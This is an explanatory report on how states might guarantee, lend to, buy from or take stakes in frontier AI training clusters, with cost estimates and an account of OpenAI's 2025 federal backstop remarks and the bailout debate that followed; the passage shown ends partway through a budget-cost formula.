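# Government guarantees and public money for frontier AI training clusters

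## What a training cluster costs and how a state can pay for one

A frontier training cluster is a set of AI processors connected to work as one machine and large enough to train the most advanced models. Big technology companies used to pay for their computers with the cash their businesses earned. That cash no longer covers the cost, and *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) documents a shift towards debt. The companies that develop the most advanced models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have less cash. They plan installations costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their profits, according to *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Some companies and governments have therefore asked whether states should guarantee the loans, share the cost or build the clusters themselves.

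### What a cluster is

To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers until the outputs improve. A single chip would take far too long, so the developer splits the work among tens of thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. One slow connection can hold up the whole cluster, so the network is as much a part of the machine as the chips. Most chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), mainly from Nvidia, though Google designs its own chips, called TPUs.

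Answering users' requests with a finished model is a separate job, which engineers call inference. It often has to be fast, so companies like to do it near their customers. Training can be done far from customers, so developers can put it wherever power is cheap and plentiful. Fortune (2026) describes the resulting sites in rural Texas, Arizona and Wyoming, some covering thousands of acres.

A large data centre may contain more than one cluster. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings under a single owner or operator as one data centre, even if no network connects them, and a company can divide a site among many users and jobs. A site's size is therefore only a rough guide to the size of the training run it can hold.

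### Land, power, building and chips

Builders measure data centres by electrical power. Here, a gigawatt (GW) means the total power a site can draw, and an IT-gigawatt (IT-GW) means a gigawatt that reaches the computing equipment. Cooling and electrical losses take up the difference. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the site power needed for one IT-GW at 1.2 GW for the big cloud companies and 1.4 GW for most others. Many sources publish cost figures without making clear whether they use GW or IT-GW, and the choice can change the result by a fifth or more.

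Epoch AI estimates a cost of $38 billion per GW of IT power, or typically about $30 billion per GW of total power. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, the economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) independently prices a 200-megawatt training campus at $8.2 billion, which scales to $41 billion per GW of total power.

| | Epoch AI, per IT-GW | Van Nieuwerburgh, per GW of total power |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network | $26bn | $28bn |
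| Building | $12bn, with land and power connection | $11bn |
| Power connection | in the line above | $2bn |
| Total | $38bn | $41bn |

On the same basis, Van Nieuwerburgh's figure is about $49 billion per IT-GW, nearly a third above Epoch AI's, so the gap is wider than their totals suggest. This is partly because Van Nieuwerburgh prices a newer Nvidia system at about $4 million a rack, while Epoch AI uses the previous one at a little over $3 million. The next generation costs even more. Foxconn, which assembles the racks, expects up to $47 billion per gigawatt with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Estimates have long differed this much. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) compared $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein with $50–60 billion from Nvidia,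 which sells the chips and was probably looking ahead to later models. So $38 billion per IT-GW is a usable estimate, but it is low for a cluster that opens in 2027 or 2028.

The Chinese finance portal 金融界's *图解｜建造并运营一座数据中心有多“烧钱”？* (2026) reproduces Epoch AI's cost model, which spreads each purchase over its useful life. A site of one IT-GW costs about $7.6 billion a year in capital: $5.02 billion for servers, $1.17 billion for the network, $1.39 billion for the building and its equipment, $20 million for substations and other utility works, and only $13 million for land. Running the site adds roughly $0.9 billion a year, including $594 million for electricity. The power figures are for a site connected to the public grid. A developer that builds its own gas plant because the grid lacks capacity pays considerably more.

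### Three yardsticks

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest operating AI data centre, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power in November 2026. It had overtaken SpaceX's Colossus 2, which had 946 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI bases its data centre figures on satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

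Private spending is the second point of comparison. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in 2026 Amazon expects to invest $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together, the four largest US cloud companies expect to invest up to $740 billion, though not all of it goes into AI.

The third is the price of $38 billion per IT-GW. At that price, New Carlisle's equipment and buildings would cost about $39 billion, and the four companies' budgets would pay for about 19 IT-GW. A public programme with $1 billion could buy about 26 MW, or 2.5 percent of New Carlisle's capacity.

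All of these figures will date quickly, so a public cluster is best compared with the frontier on the date it opens. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued and a state took two years to open a cluster, the record would be about ten times higher at opening than when the state announced the plan. Power grows more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. The largest site now planned, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, a little over twice New Carlisle's level today.

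### Why some developers pay more to borrow

A lender wants to know whether the borrower will repay and what the lender can recover if it does not. Amazon and Microsoft can point to decades of profits from many businesses. Rating agencies rate such companies investment grade, meaning they judge default unlikely, so cautious lenders are willing to lend to them. OpenAI and Anthropic were still losing money in September 2026, when their bankers were lobbying for the lowest investment grade, BBB-. The journalist 鲍 explains in *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级* that this rating would let them sell bonds to insurers and banks whose rules bar them from buying riskier debt. By late November the market expected a BB rating for Anthropic, below investment grade, according to a column by 用钱之道 (2026), *Anthropic拿垃圾债评级，那OpenAI未来发债会是什么水平*. The column attributes this to the company's short history, its lack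 of profit and some $900 billion of promised computing purchases.

A guarantee can lower the interest on a cluster's debt, as Anthropic's lease of more than one gigawatt of TPUs shows. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to a company set up to buy the racks and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, a supplier of the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Epoch AI reports that the largest part of the covered debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while the uncovered $4.5 billion pays 8.5 percent. On $30 billion, that gap of 2.75 percentage points comes to $825 million a year. This figure overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the uncovered lenders are also repaid after the others and would want extra interest for that alone.

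Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds charged AI companies an average of 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate, barely more than the 6.1 they charged other companies. Their AI category includes cloud and data firms, and its average loan is $169 million, so the average is a poor guide to what a young lab would pay to borrow $30 billion. They also say lenders may be underestimating the risk.

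Lenders also consider the collateral, the property they can seize and sell if the borrower defaults. Chips, servers and network make up about two-thirds of a cluster's cost, and they age fast. Airlines have long borrowed against aircraft, which hold their value for decades. In a March 2026 draft, Van Nieuwerburgh argues that AI hardware is worse collateral than aircraft because it has a shorter economic life and its price depends on how models develop and how much computing people want. Nobody yet knows how long that life is. Epoch AI calculates that a site of one IT-GW costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

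Suppose a lender advances $20 billion against chips worth $26 billion, a loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the collateral's value) of 77 percent. The borrower repays in equal parts over five years but defaults after two, owing $12 billion. If the chips lose value evenly over five years, they are still worth $15.6 billion, enough to cover the debt. If they lose it evenly over three years, they are worth $8.7 billion and the lender is $3.3 billion short. The shortfall could be larger, because a lab is most likely to default when demand for computing has collapsed and few buyers want the chips. The property investors' magazine PREA Quarterly (2026) lists GPUs that depreciate faster than their leases run among the sector's weaknesses.

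Weak collateral can still support borrowing. The investors behind the uncovered $4.5 billion accepted Anthropic's promise and the racks as security, but charged for the risk. Epoch AI concludes from this deal, and from some $15 billion of data-centre loans that Google partly supports, that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. If that is right, a state guarantee would mostly make private borrowing cheaper or replace a guarantee that a supplier would otherwise have given. But Epoch's conclusion depends on suppliers with strong credit and a commercial reason to help, and they may not back every developer or every amount.

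### What a state can offer

Governments have seven main instruments. The table runs from the least state involvement to the most.

| Instrument | Who pays to build | Who bears the loss if the project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | Owners and private lenders, with a smaller tax bill | Owners and lenders; the state loses the tax it gave up |
| Land and permits | Owners and private lenders, on a site from the state | Owners and lenders; the state may get back a half-built site |
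| Loan guarantee | Owners and private lenders | Owners first, then the state, up to the sum it guaranteed |
| Direct loan | Owners and the state | Owners first, then the state |
| Advance purchase of computing time | Owners and lenders, who count on the state's payments | Owners and lenders if the site never opens; the state if it must pay for time it no longer needs |
| Equity stake | The state and the other shareholders, often with lenders | Shareholders, including the state, before any lender |
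| State ownership | The state | The state |

A tax credit reduces a company's tax bill, so it does little for a developer with no profit to tax unless the state pays out the unused part in cash. A sales tax exemption saves the buyer money on every server, even if the buyer makes no profit. Most US states already exempt data-centre equipment. At a rate of 6 percent, the exemption on $26 billion of hardware would be worth about $1.6 billion, many times the price of the land.

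Land from the state saves developers time more than money. They can wait several years for a grid connection and permits, so a public site that already has both is worth far more than the land alone.

A loan guarantee is a promise to repay lenders if the borrower does not. Broadcom made such a promise for Anthropic. People in the industry often call this a backstop, a loose term for almost any promise to absorb losses. The government pays only after a default, which makes a guarantee look cheap when it is signed, though US law requires an estimate of the expected loss in advance. A guarantee also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss. Lenders with a full guarantee have little reason to check whether there will be demand for the computing power.

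A residual value guarantee is a narrower promise, under which the guarantor pays the difference if an asset is worth less than a stated sum at a stated time. Meta gave one to the investors in its Hyperion site in Louisiana. Meta can leave at the end of any four-year lease, but if the property then sells for less than the guaranteed minimum, Meta pays the shortfall. A state could make the same promise about chips, and would then bear the risk that worries lenders most, which is that the chips will lose their value too quickly.

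A direct loan exposes the state to much the same loss as a full guarantee, but the state provides the money at the start and judges for itself which borrowers are likely to repay.

In an advance purchase, the state acts as an anchor customer by committing early to buy a large share of the cluster's computing time, so that lenders can count on the revenue. How much risk moves to the state depends on the contract. If the government must pay whether or not it uses the computers, lenders can treat its promise almost like a government bond. If it can cancel each year, they have much less assurance that the revenue will continue.

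An equity stake makes the state a part-owner, which is repaid last but shares in any gains. In August 2025 the US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had awarded the company but not yet paid. Intel makes chips, not training clusters, but the purchase showed that the government would hold shares in a technology company it considered strategic. The same sum would cover less than a quarter of the cost of one IT-GW.

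If the state owns the cluster, the government controls who uses it but must pay all the costs, which continue after the cluster opens. According to Epoch AI's figures, servers and network equipment alone cost $6.2 billion a year per gigawatt of IT capacity, because the owner must keep replacing them to stay at the frontier.

A state can put more money at risk while being less involved. Taxpayers could lose more on a guarantee of $30 billion in debt than on the Intel purchase, even though under the guarantee the state owns nothing and may never have to pay.

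### Frontier training and general access

Many governments that say they are investing in AI computing are paying for public compute programmes, not frontier training. These programmes buy AI processors, or time on them, and divide them among chosen users such as university researchers, start-ups, hospitals and government agencies. A scientist may need eight GPUs for a week, and a start-up a few hundred for a month to adapt an existing model. A programme can serve thousands of such users well with machines in several cities and no fast network between them.

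A frontier training run needs a very large number of chips on one network for weeks or months without a break. Total chip counts can therefore mislead. In June 2025 the record site had the computing power of about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by Epoch AI's count. A national programme that gave all of its 10,000 H100s to one team would have supplied about 3 percent of that. According to researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than New Carlisle.

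General access may well be the better use of public money, since it reaches people whom the market serves badly and a finance ministry can afford it. But its budget should not be counted as money for frontier training. A state that helps finance a privately owned frontier site also has no assurance that the owner will train anything there. The owner can use the same chips to run models for paying customers, and will do whichever earns more unless the contract forbids it.

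## OpenAI's remarks on a federal loan guarantee, November 2025

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested that the US government could guarantee loans for AI chips, then withdrew the idea the same night. The White House ruled out a bailout the next day. The government never offered a guarantee, so there is no amount to compare with the cost of a cluster. But a frontier developer had publicly explained what a federal guarantee would do for it, and Americans have since argued about whether taxpayers should back AI companies.

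### Three days in November

In November 2025, investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion, although it had not yet made a profit. It had signed $1.1 trillion of agreements with chipmakers and cloud companies, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. At a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, took questions about how it would pay for the newest chips.

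Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'* gives the fullest account of the exchange. Friar said OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments. When the interviewer, Sarah Krouse, asked her to explain, she spoke of "the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Krouse asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and Friar replied, "Exactly." The backstop she meant was therefore a loan guarantee.

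Friar said such a guarantee would make the loans cheaper and raise the loan-to-value ratio, so that OpenAI could borrow more against each dollar of its owners' money. For a company short of cash, the higher ratio may matter more than the lower interest. For example, if lenders advanced 60 percent of the cost of a one IT-GW cluster, which is $38 billion at Epoch AI's price, the owners would have to supply $15.2 billion. If a federal guarantee led lenders to advance 80 percent, the owners would need $7.6 billion per cluster and could start two with the same money.

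However, the guarantee would halve the owners' money, which absorbs the first losses. If the project failed and everything sold for half its cost, lenders without a guarantee would lose $3.8 billion. With a guarantee, the shortfall would be $11.4 billion, and the taxpayer would cover it. These figures are illustrative, because Friar gave no percentages. She linked the need for a guarantee to doubts about how long AI data centres will last, according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025). The government would therefore have taken on the risk that makes chips poor collateral.

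Krouse also asked whether OpenAI was discussing a guarantee with the White House. Friar replied that officials often sought the company's views but that there was "nothing to announce". Late that evening she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". She said she had meant that the government and the private sector must both play their part in building industrial capacity. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the interview, in which she had described how a guarantee affects the terms of a loan.

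A podcast released the same day made things worse for the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the economist Tyler Cowen that he expected the government to end up as "the insurer of last resort", and Gizmodo set the remark beside Friar's. Altman and Cowen had recorded the conversation on 17 October, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), so it was probably not part of a joint appeal with Friar. Altman later said he had been thinking of catastrophes such as a nationwide cyberattack carried out with AI, not companies that lose money.

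On Thursday 6 November, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, and if one failed, others would take its place. According to WMBD Radio, he also said the government would make it easier to get permits and generate power, with the aim of building quickly without raising household electricity rates.

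Altman posted a long statement a few hours later, much of which CIOL (2025) quotes. He wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He applied this to OpenAI as well, writing, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail". He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States, which he considered a different matter because they would rebuild a supply chain for the whole country. He also suggested that governments could build and own AI infrastructure, provided they also kept the gains.

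In the same post, Altman said OpenAI was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected to end 2025 with annualized revenue of more than $20 billion, Reuters reported. The commitments average $175 billion a year, almost nine times that revenue, which helps explain why people had taken Friar's words seriously.

On Friday 7 November, US officials speaking anonymously told Bloomberg that the administration was not considering a financial backstop for AI companies and had no plans to (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, Bloomberg Government, 2025). Anonymous statements carry less weight than a formal decision would, but these went further than Sacks had. He had ruled out a bailout, which usually means help for a company that is already failing, whereas Friar had described a promise made in advance to lenders.

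### OpenAI's letters to the government

OpenAI had been writing to the administration about finance since the spring. On 13 March 2025 Chris Lehane (2025), who runs its government relations, sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy proposals for its AI Action Plan. He noted that data centres need a great deal of capital, especially for newcomers competing with the big cloud companies. He backed several ideas that he credited to the administration, including a sovereign wealth fund, government purchases of computing power "and guarantees", and tax credits and loans that would provide "credit enhancement", which means anything that makes lenders more confident of repayment.

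It is not clear what kind of guarantee Lehane meant. He mentioned it together with government purchases, and said the aim was to supply the government with computing power and show markets that there would be demand. That sounds more like a promise to buy than to repay lenders. Credit enhancement is a broader term, and a loan guarantee is one of its standard forms.

OpenAI came closest to asking for help with its own sites in a letter of 7 May to the Department of Energy, which had invited ideas for data centres on federal land. Chan Park (2025), the company's head of policy for the US and Canada, asked the government to support "newer entrants" with low-interest loans, purchase guarantees and cost sharing, both on and off federal land. OpenAI almost certainly counted itself among these entrants. Park proposed an "AI Supercomputer loan facility" that would pool money from several agencies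 and lend it on common terms. He also listed what OpenAI looks for in a site, starting with at least 300 acres of buildable land.

On 27 October, nine days before Friar's interview, Lehane (2025) wrote to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office. The letter became the centre of the dispute when Bloomberg reported it on 7 November. It contains two requests for financial help, each for a different group.

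| Letter | Help requested | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2025 | Sovereign wealth fund, government purchases and guarantees, tax credits, loans | Builders of AI data centres, especially newcomers |
| 7 May 2025 | Low-interest loans, purchase guarantees, cost sharing | Newer entrants building AI supercomputers |
| 27 October 2025 | Wider use of the chip tax credit | Chip suppliers, makers of grid equipment and AI servers, and AI data centres |
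| 27 October 2025 | Grants, cost sharing, loans, loan guarantees | Manufacturers, chiefly of grid equipment, metals and materials for chips |

Lehane wrote that the grants, loans and guarantees should give "manufacturers" the certainty and capital to expand. He named transformers, switchgear, cables, copper, aluminium, electrical steel and rare earths. That passage does not mention data centres, so the October letter does not contradict Altman's denial. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. OpenAI would have gained indirectly, through cheaper equipment and shorter waits. The Decoder (2025) objected that even loans or guarantees for the whole sector would shift risk to the public, and that a dominant company like OpenAI would benefit most.

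The May letter is more awkward for Altman, because in it Park asked for low-interest federal loans for a group of developers that plainly included OpenAI. Such loans are about as risky for the government as guarantees. Altman could truthfully say that in these letters OpenAI had not asked for a federal guarantee on loans for its own data centres. But it had asked for something close to one six months earlier, so his post reads more like a change of policy than a correction of a misunderstanding.

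### The chip tax credit

Lehane asked for the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit to be extended to data centres. Congress created the credit in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 to bring chip factories back to the United States. A company that builds one can take 35 percent of its qualifying investment off its tax bill, and can claim the money in cash if it owes too little tax. Lehane argued that extending the credit would lower the cost of capital, reduce the risk of early investment and draw in private money.

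If the whole cost of a cluster qualified, the credit would be worth $13.3 billion per IT-GW. Lehane said OpenAI's planned American sites would total almost 7 GW and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. If all of that investment qualified, the government would give up about $140 billion. The real figure would depend on whether Congress counted the chips, which are most of the cost. The credit would go to whoever owned the property, so where a partner owns a site, OpenAI would gain only through lower rent.

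OpenAI thus disowned the guarantee while asking for something that would probably cost taxpayers more. Unlike a guarantee, the credit costs the government money even if the cluster succeeds. On the $30.4 billion loan in the earlier example, a guarantee would cost as much as the credit only if taxpayers lost nearly 44 cents on every dollar they guaranteed. But the credit does less than a guarantee to encourage careless lending.

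The administration could not have widened the credit alone. Lehane suggested that it work with Congress, and Outlook Business' *OpenAI Urges US to Widen Chips Act Tax Credit* also says new legislation would probably be needed.

### Warren's letters and the implicit guarantee

The denials did not satisfy Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. On 18 November 2025 she wrote to Sacks and Kratsios to ask what help they planned for AI companies, and whether they would use the chip credit or the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government finance production it considers essential to national defence (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She also asked for a record of any meetings with AI companies about a backstop, and details of any plan for one, "explicit or implicit".

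Warren wrote that OpenAI had asked for guarantees under the Defense Production Act that could support its commercial data centres. She misread the October letter, in which Lehane had proposed using the Act for industrial suppliers, but her main argument does not depend on this claim. She suspected OpenAI of deliberately trying to entangle itself so deeply with the government and the economy that officials would have to rescue it.

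Economists call the expectation of a government rescue an implicit guarantee. It can arise without any vote or contract. A developer promises to buy computing power for many years, and its suppliers borrow against that promise to build the capacity. If the developer fails, the suppliers lose their main customer and may default, which spreads the losses to their lenders. Officials who fear a wider crisis then step in. If lenders expect this from the start, they charge less interest, and the company gets part of the benefit of a government guarantee without paying for it. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac borrowed cheaply for decades because investors assumed that the federal government would rescue them, as it did in 2008.

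OpenAI's contracts include a $300 billion partnership with Oracle and the $500 billion Stargate project with Oracle and SoftBank, according to AFP. Matt Calkins, who runs the software company Appian, told Quartz that Altman seemed to be trying to make OpenAI too big to fail by signing large deals with many partners who would not want it to collapse. Nobody has produced evidence that this was the purpose, and a company that needed more computing power than any one supplier could provide would sign many of the same contracts.

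Sacks's point about the five developers addresses only part of Warren's concern. If OpenAI failed while its rivals were healthy, the country would still have frontier AI, because the rivals could serve OpenAI's customers, hire its researchers and perhaps lease its data centres. But they would not have to pay its debts or honour its contracts, so its suppliers and lenders could still lose a lot of money. If OpenAI failed because demand for AI had fallen generally, its rivals would be struggling too.

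Investors in Anthropic's chip lease wanted 8.5 percent on the debt that Broadcom did not cover. Had they been sure of a federal rescue, they would have accepted a lower return, so they do not seem to have been counting on the federal government to save a single developer. They may still expect it to help banks and insurers in a general crash, which would be the more likely kind of rescue.

The White House did not answer Warren's letter, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). On 29 January 2026 she wrote to Altman instead. She pointed to OpenAI's losses of $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025 and accused the company of preparing the ground for government guarantees while its executives and investors kept the profits. She asked him to explain by 13 February how OpenAI would meet its spending commitments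 and in what circumstances it would seek public help. In both letters she called tax credits and loan guarantees important tools for supporting American industry and jobs, as long as taxpayers did not carry the risk while executives and investors took the gains.

*The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) describes how the public may already be exposed to AI losses through life insurance. Private credit firms own many AI-related assets, and many of their parent companies also own life insurers, onto which they can unload bad loans. If a life insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders with money collected from other insurers, which in many states can deduct these payments from their taxes. Taxpayers could therefore bear part of the loss on a data-centre loan without Congress deciding to rescue an AI company. This would protect the policyholders, but the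 developer could still go bankrupt.

### Existing support and the public's return

Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, wrote in the Wall Street Journal on 12 November 2025 that Americans might already be bailing out the AI business through tax breaks and government contracts. The institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* sets out the case in more detail. The government support it lists includes direct investments in companies, tax credits for data centres, wider government use of AI, help with sales abroad and a $1 billion federal loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply power for Microsoft's data centres.

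The institute defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse. Most items on its list do not meet that definition and are better called subsidies, since the companies were growing fast when they received the help. The items also differ greatly in size and kind. The Three Mile Island loan equals less than 3 percent of the price of one IT-GW of computing, and it finances a power station that could sell its electricity to other customers if Microsoft left.

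In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to start an initiative to support large data-centre projects financially. The order listed loans and loan guarantees among the possible forms of support. It could not itself supply the money, and it did not commit the government to any particular project. But when officials said in November that a backstop was not on the table, the order already allowed for one of the kind Friar had described.

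In *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (2025), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone and broadcasting companies, asked what the public should expect from federal support for AI companies. Warren had similarly asked the White House how it would make sure that taxpayers shared in the benefits of any backstop. An ordinary loan guarantee gives taxpayers little share in those benefits. The government may collect a fee, but the owners keep the profit if the project succeeds, and taxpayers pay if it fails.

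### Proposals for public shares in 2026

By the summer of 2026 politicians and companies were discussing partial public ownership of the AI developers instead. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to give the federal government 50 percent of the big AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund. He wanted the public to share the profits and the government to be able to block decisions that could harm Americans. On 5 June Trump said he was discussing a "partnership" with the companies that would let the public benefit from AI, and called the idea "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*).

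Altman first pitched a version of this idea to Trump in early 2025, months before Friar's interview, according to a NOTUS report cited by Ma (2026) in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. The talks in 2026 concerned shares that companies would hand over voluntarily, with the returns going to public purposes such as dividends for every household. In July the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested 5 percent for each of the leading AI companies, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

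At the $850 billion valuation given in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026), 5 percent of OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion, a little more than the cost of a cluster of one IT-GW. But a gift of shares would not help to build one, because it would transfer value from OpenAI's shareholders to the public without giving the company any cash. The government's stake in Intel was different, because it took those shares in return for grants. Stan also pointed out in June that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans equity in the AI companies.

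OpenAI might have other reasons to make such a gift. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, mentioned winning over the public or Trump and securing government contracts. A public stake could also strengthen the implicit guarantee. If every household received a dividend from OpenAI, politicians would find it harder to let the company fail. The effect of a 5 percent stake might be small, since a rescue could cost far more than the stake was worth. If the government held 50 percent and took part in major decisions, voters would probably also hold the government responsible if the company failed.

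Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, joked that he could almost support Sanders's bill as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened the public with predictions of mass job losses. But he opposed it for another reason. He warned that government ownership would hasten a merger of corporate and state power, and that officials could use AI to watch citizens and control what they read. Sanders sees government influence over the companies as a safeguard, so the two men disagree mainly about whether the state or the companies are more likely to abuse the technology, and much less about how the clusters are paid for.

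When TIME magazine asked Trump about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might. Maybe I could do that", according to Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. This differed sharply from Sacks's position in November 2025 that the government should clear the way for building and let the market choose the winners. Yet neither Trump's remark nor the talks about donated shares included a promise to cover anyone's losses. A private company, Nvidia, was in talks in July 2026 to guarantee $250 billion of debt for OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*.

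### Attempts to rule out a rescue

Opposition to a bailout is one of the few positions on AI that the American left and right share. In November 2025 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, told a congressional hearing that the government should not consider a bailout if the AI bubble burst. Quartz noted that this put her on the same side as the White House. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, did not rule one out, but said he would not approve it without strict oversight in place beforehand.

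Campaigners pressed for a firmer commitment in 2026. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urged policymakers to prepare before a crash to refuse the companies' requests for help. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, told Democrats that they could win a lasting majority after a crash, but only if they refused to rescue the industry. They had in mind the anger that followed the bank rescues of 2008.

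On 28 October 2026 two House Democrats, Greg Casar of Texas and Maxine Waters of California, presented a resolution against federal rescues of AI companies and of financial institutions that face insolvency because they invested in AI (Luckey 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). Failing businesses would go through bankruptcy, and executives who had broken the law would face the consequences. In *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, Bolt (2026) urged Republicans to support the resolution as a defence of the free market.

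Casar and Waters addressed the most likely route to a rescue when they included the financial institutions. But their resolution is nonbinding, so even if it passed, it would not stop a later Congress or president from approving a rescue. A binding law would be stronger, though Congress could repeal it in an emergency. In 2008 the House voted down the bank rescue on 29 September, share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later. After that, lenders may doubt any promise to let large institutions fail.

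The resolution is also aimed at help for companies that are already insolvent, whereas Friar had described a guarantee that the government would sign before construction began. After signing, the government would be legally required to pay the lenders if the borrower defaulted, whatever Congress had resolved about bailouts in the meantime.

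## How a US federal loan guarantee works and what it costs the taxpayer

The US Department of Energy already guarantees loans for energy projects on a large scale under Title XVII of the Energy Policy Act of 2005. Its Office of Energy Dominance Financing, formerly the Loan Programs Office, runs the program. The office's rules, prices and losses are the best guide to what would be involved in the guarantee that OpenAI's Sarah Friar described.

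### From application to default

Congress widened the programme in July 2025 through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The department can now guarantee up to $250 billion of loans under section 1706 through September 2028, according to its rule in the Federal Register (2025). A project qualifies if it reuses or replaces energy infrastructure that has shut down, raises the output of infrastructure that still runs, or helps supply electricity that the grid needs to stay reliable. Congress dropped the condition that these projects limit pollution, but it still applies under section 1703, an older part of the programme for new energy technologies.

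The Department of Energy's *Program Guidance for the Title 17 Energy Financing Program* (2026) sets out the procedure. An applicant talks informally with the department, then applies in two parts. Staff first check whether the project is eligible, then whether it is ready to build and has the reasonable prospect of repaying the loan that the law requires. If the project passes, outside engineers, lawyers and financial advisers examine it. The applicant pays their fees, typically $3–6 million, even if the loan never closes.

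The White House budget office, the Treasury and an internal credit board then review the terms. If the energy secretary approves, the department offers a conditional commitment, which lists what the borrower must do before it gets any money. Reaching this stage commonly takes up to a year from the formal application. The two sides sign binding contracts only at financial close.

Most of these guarantees back loans made by the federal government itself. The Federal Financing Bank, an arm of the Treasury, lends the money, and the Energy Department guarantees all of it. A borrower can go to a private lender instead, but the department then guarantees at most 90 percent of the loan. In either case, the loan can cover at most 80 percent of the project's eligible costs, and most cover 40 to 60 percent.

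A borrower from the Federal Financing Bank pays the Treasury's own interest rate, plus 0.375 percentage points, plus a risk-based charge that rises with the likelihood of default. It also pays up to $500,000 a year for monitoring, and a closing fee of 0.6 percent on the first $1 billion and 0.1 percent on the rest. On a $40 billion loan, the closing fee would be only $45 million.

If the borrower stops paying, the lender can demand the unpaid principal and interest from the Energy Department. The department must pay unless it finds that there was no default or that the borrower has since remedied it. After paying, the department takes over the lender's rights and can seize the collateral and finish, operate, lease or sell it. When the lender is the Federal Financing Bank, this payment only moves money within the government. The taxpayer loses whatever the department cannot recover from the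 borrower and the collateral. The department can also agree to give the borrower more time. This may make sense for a half-built power station, but chips lose value every month.

### The cost in the budget

Until the early 1990s the federal budget recorded a guarantee as free when the government signed it and a direct loan as costing its full amount. In the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, Congress told agencies to estimate the lifetime cost of both in advance. The result is the credit subsidy cost:

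*Credit subsidy cost = present value of expected losses − present value of fees and charges*

Written out year by year, this is

S = Σ [ pₜ × Bₜ × (1 − Rₜ) − Fₜ ] / (1 + r)ᵗ

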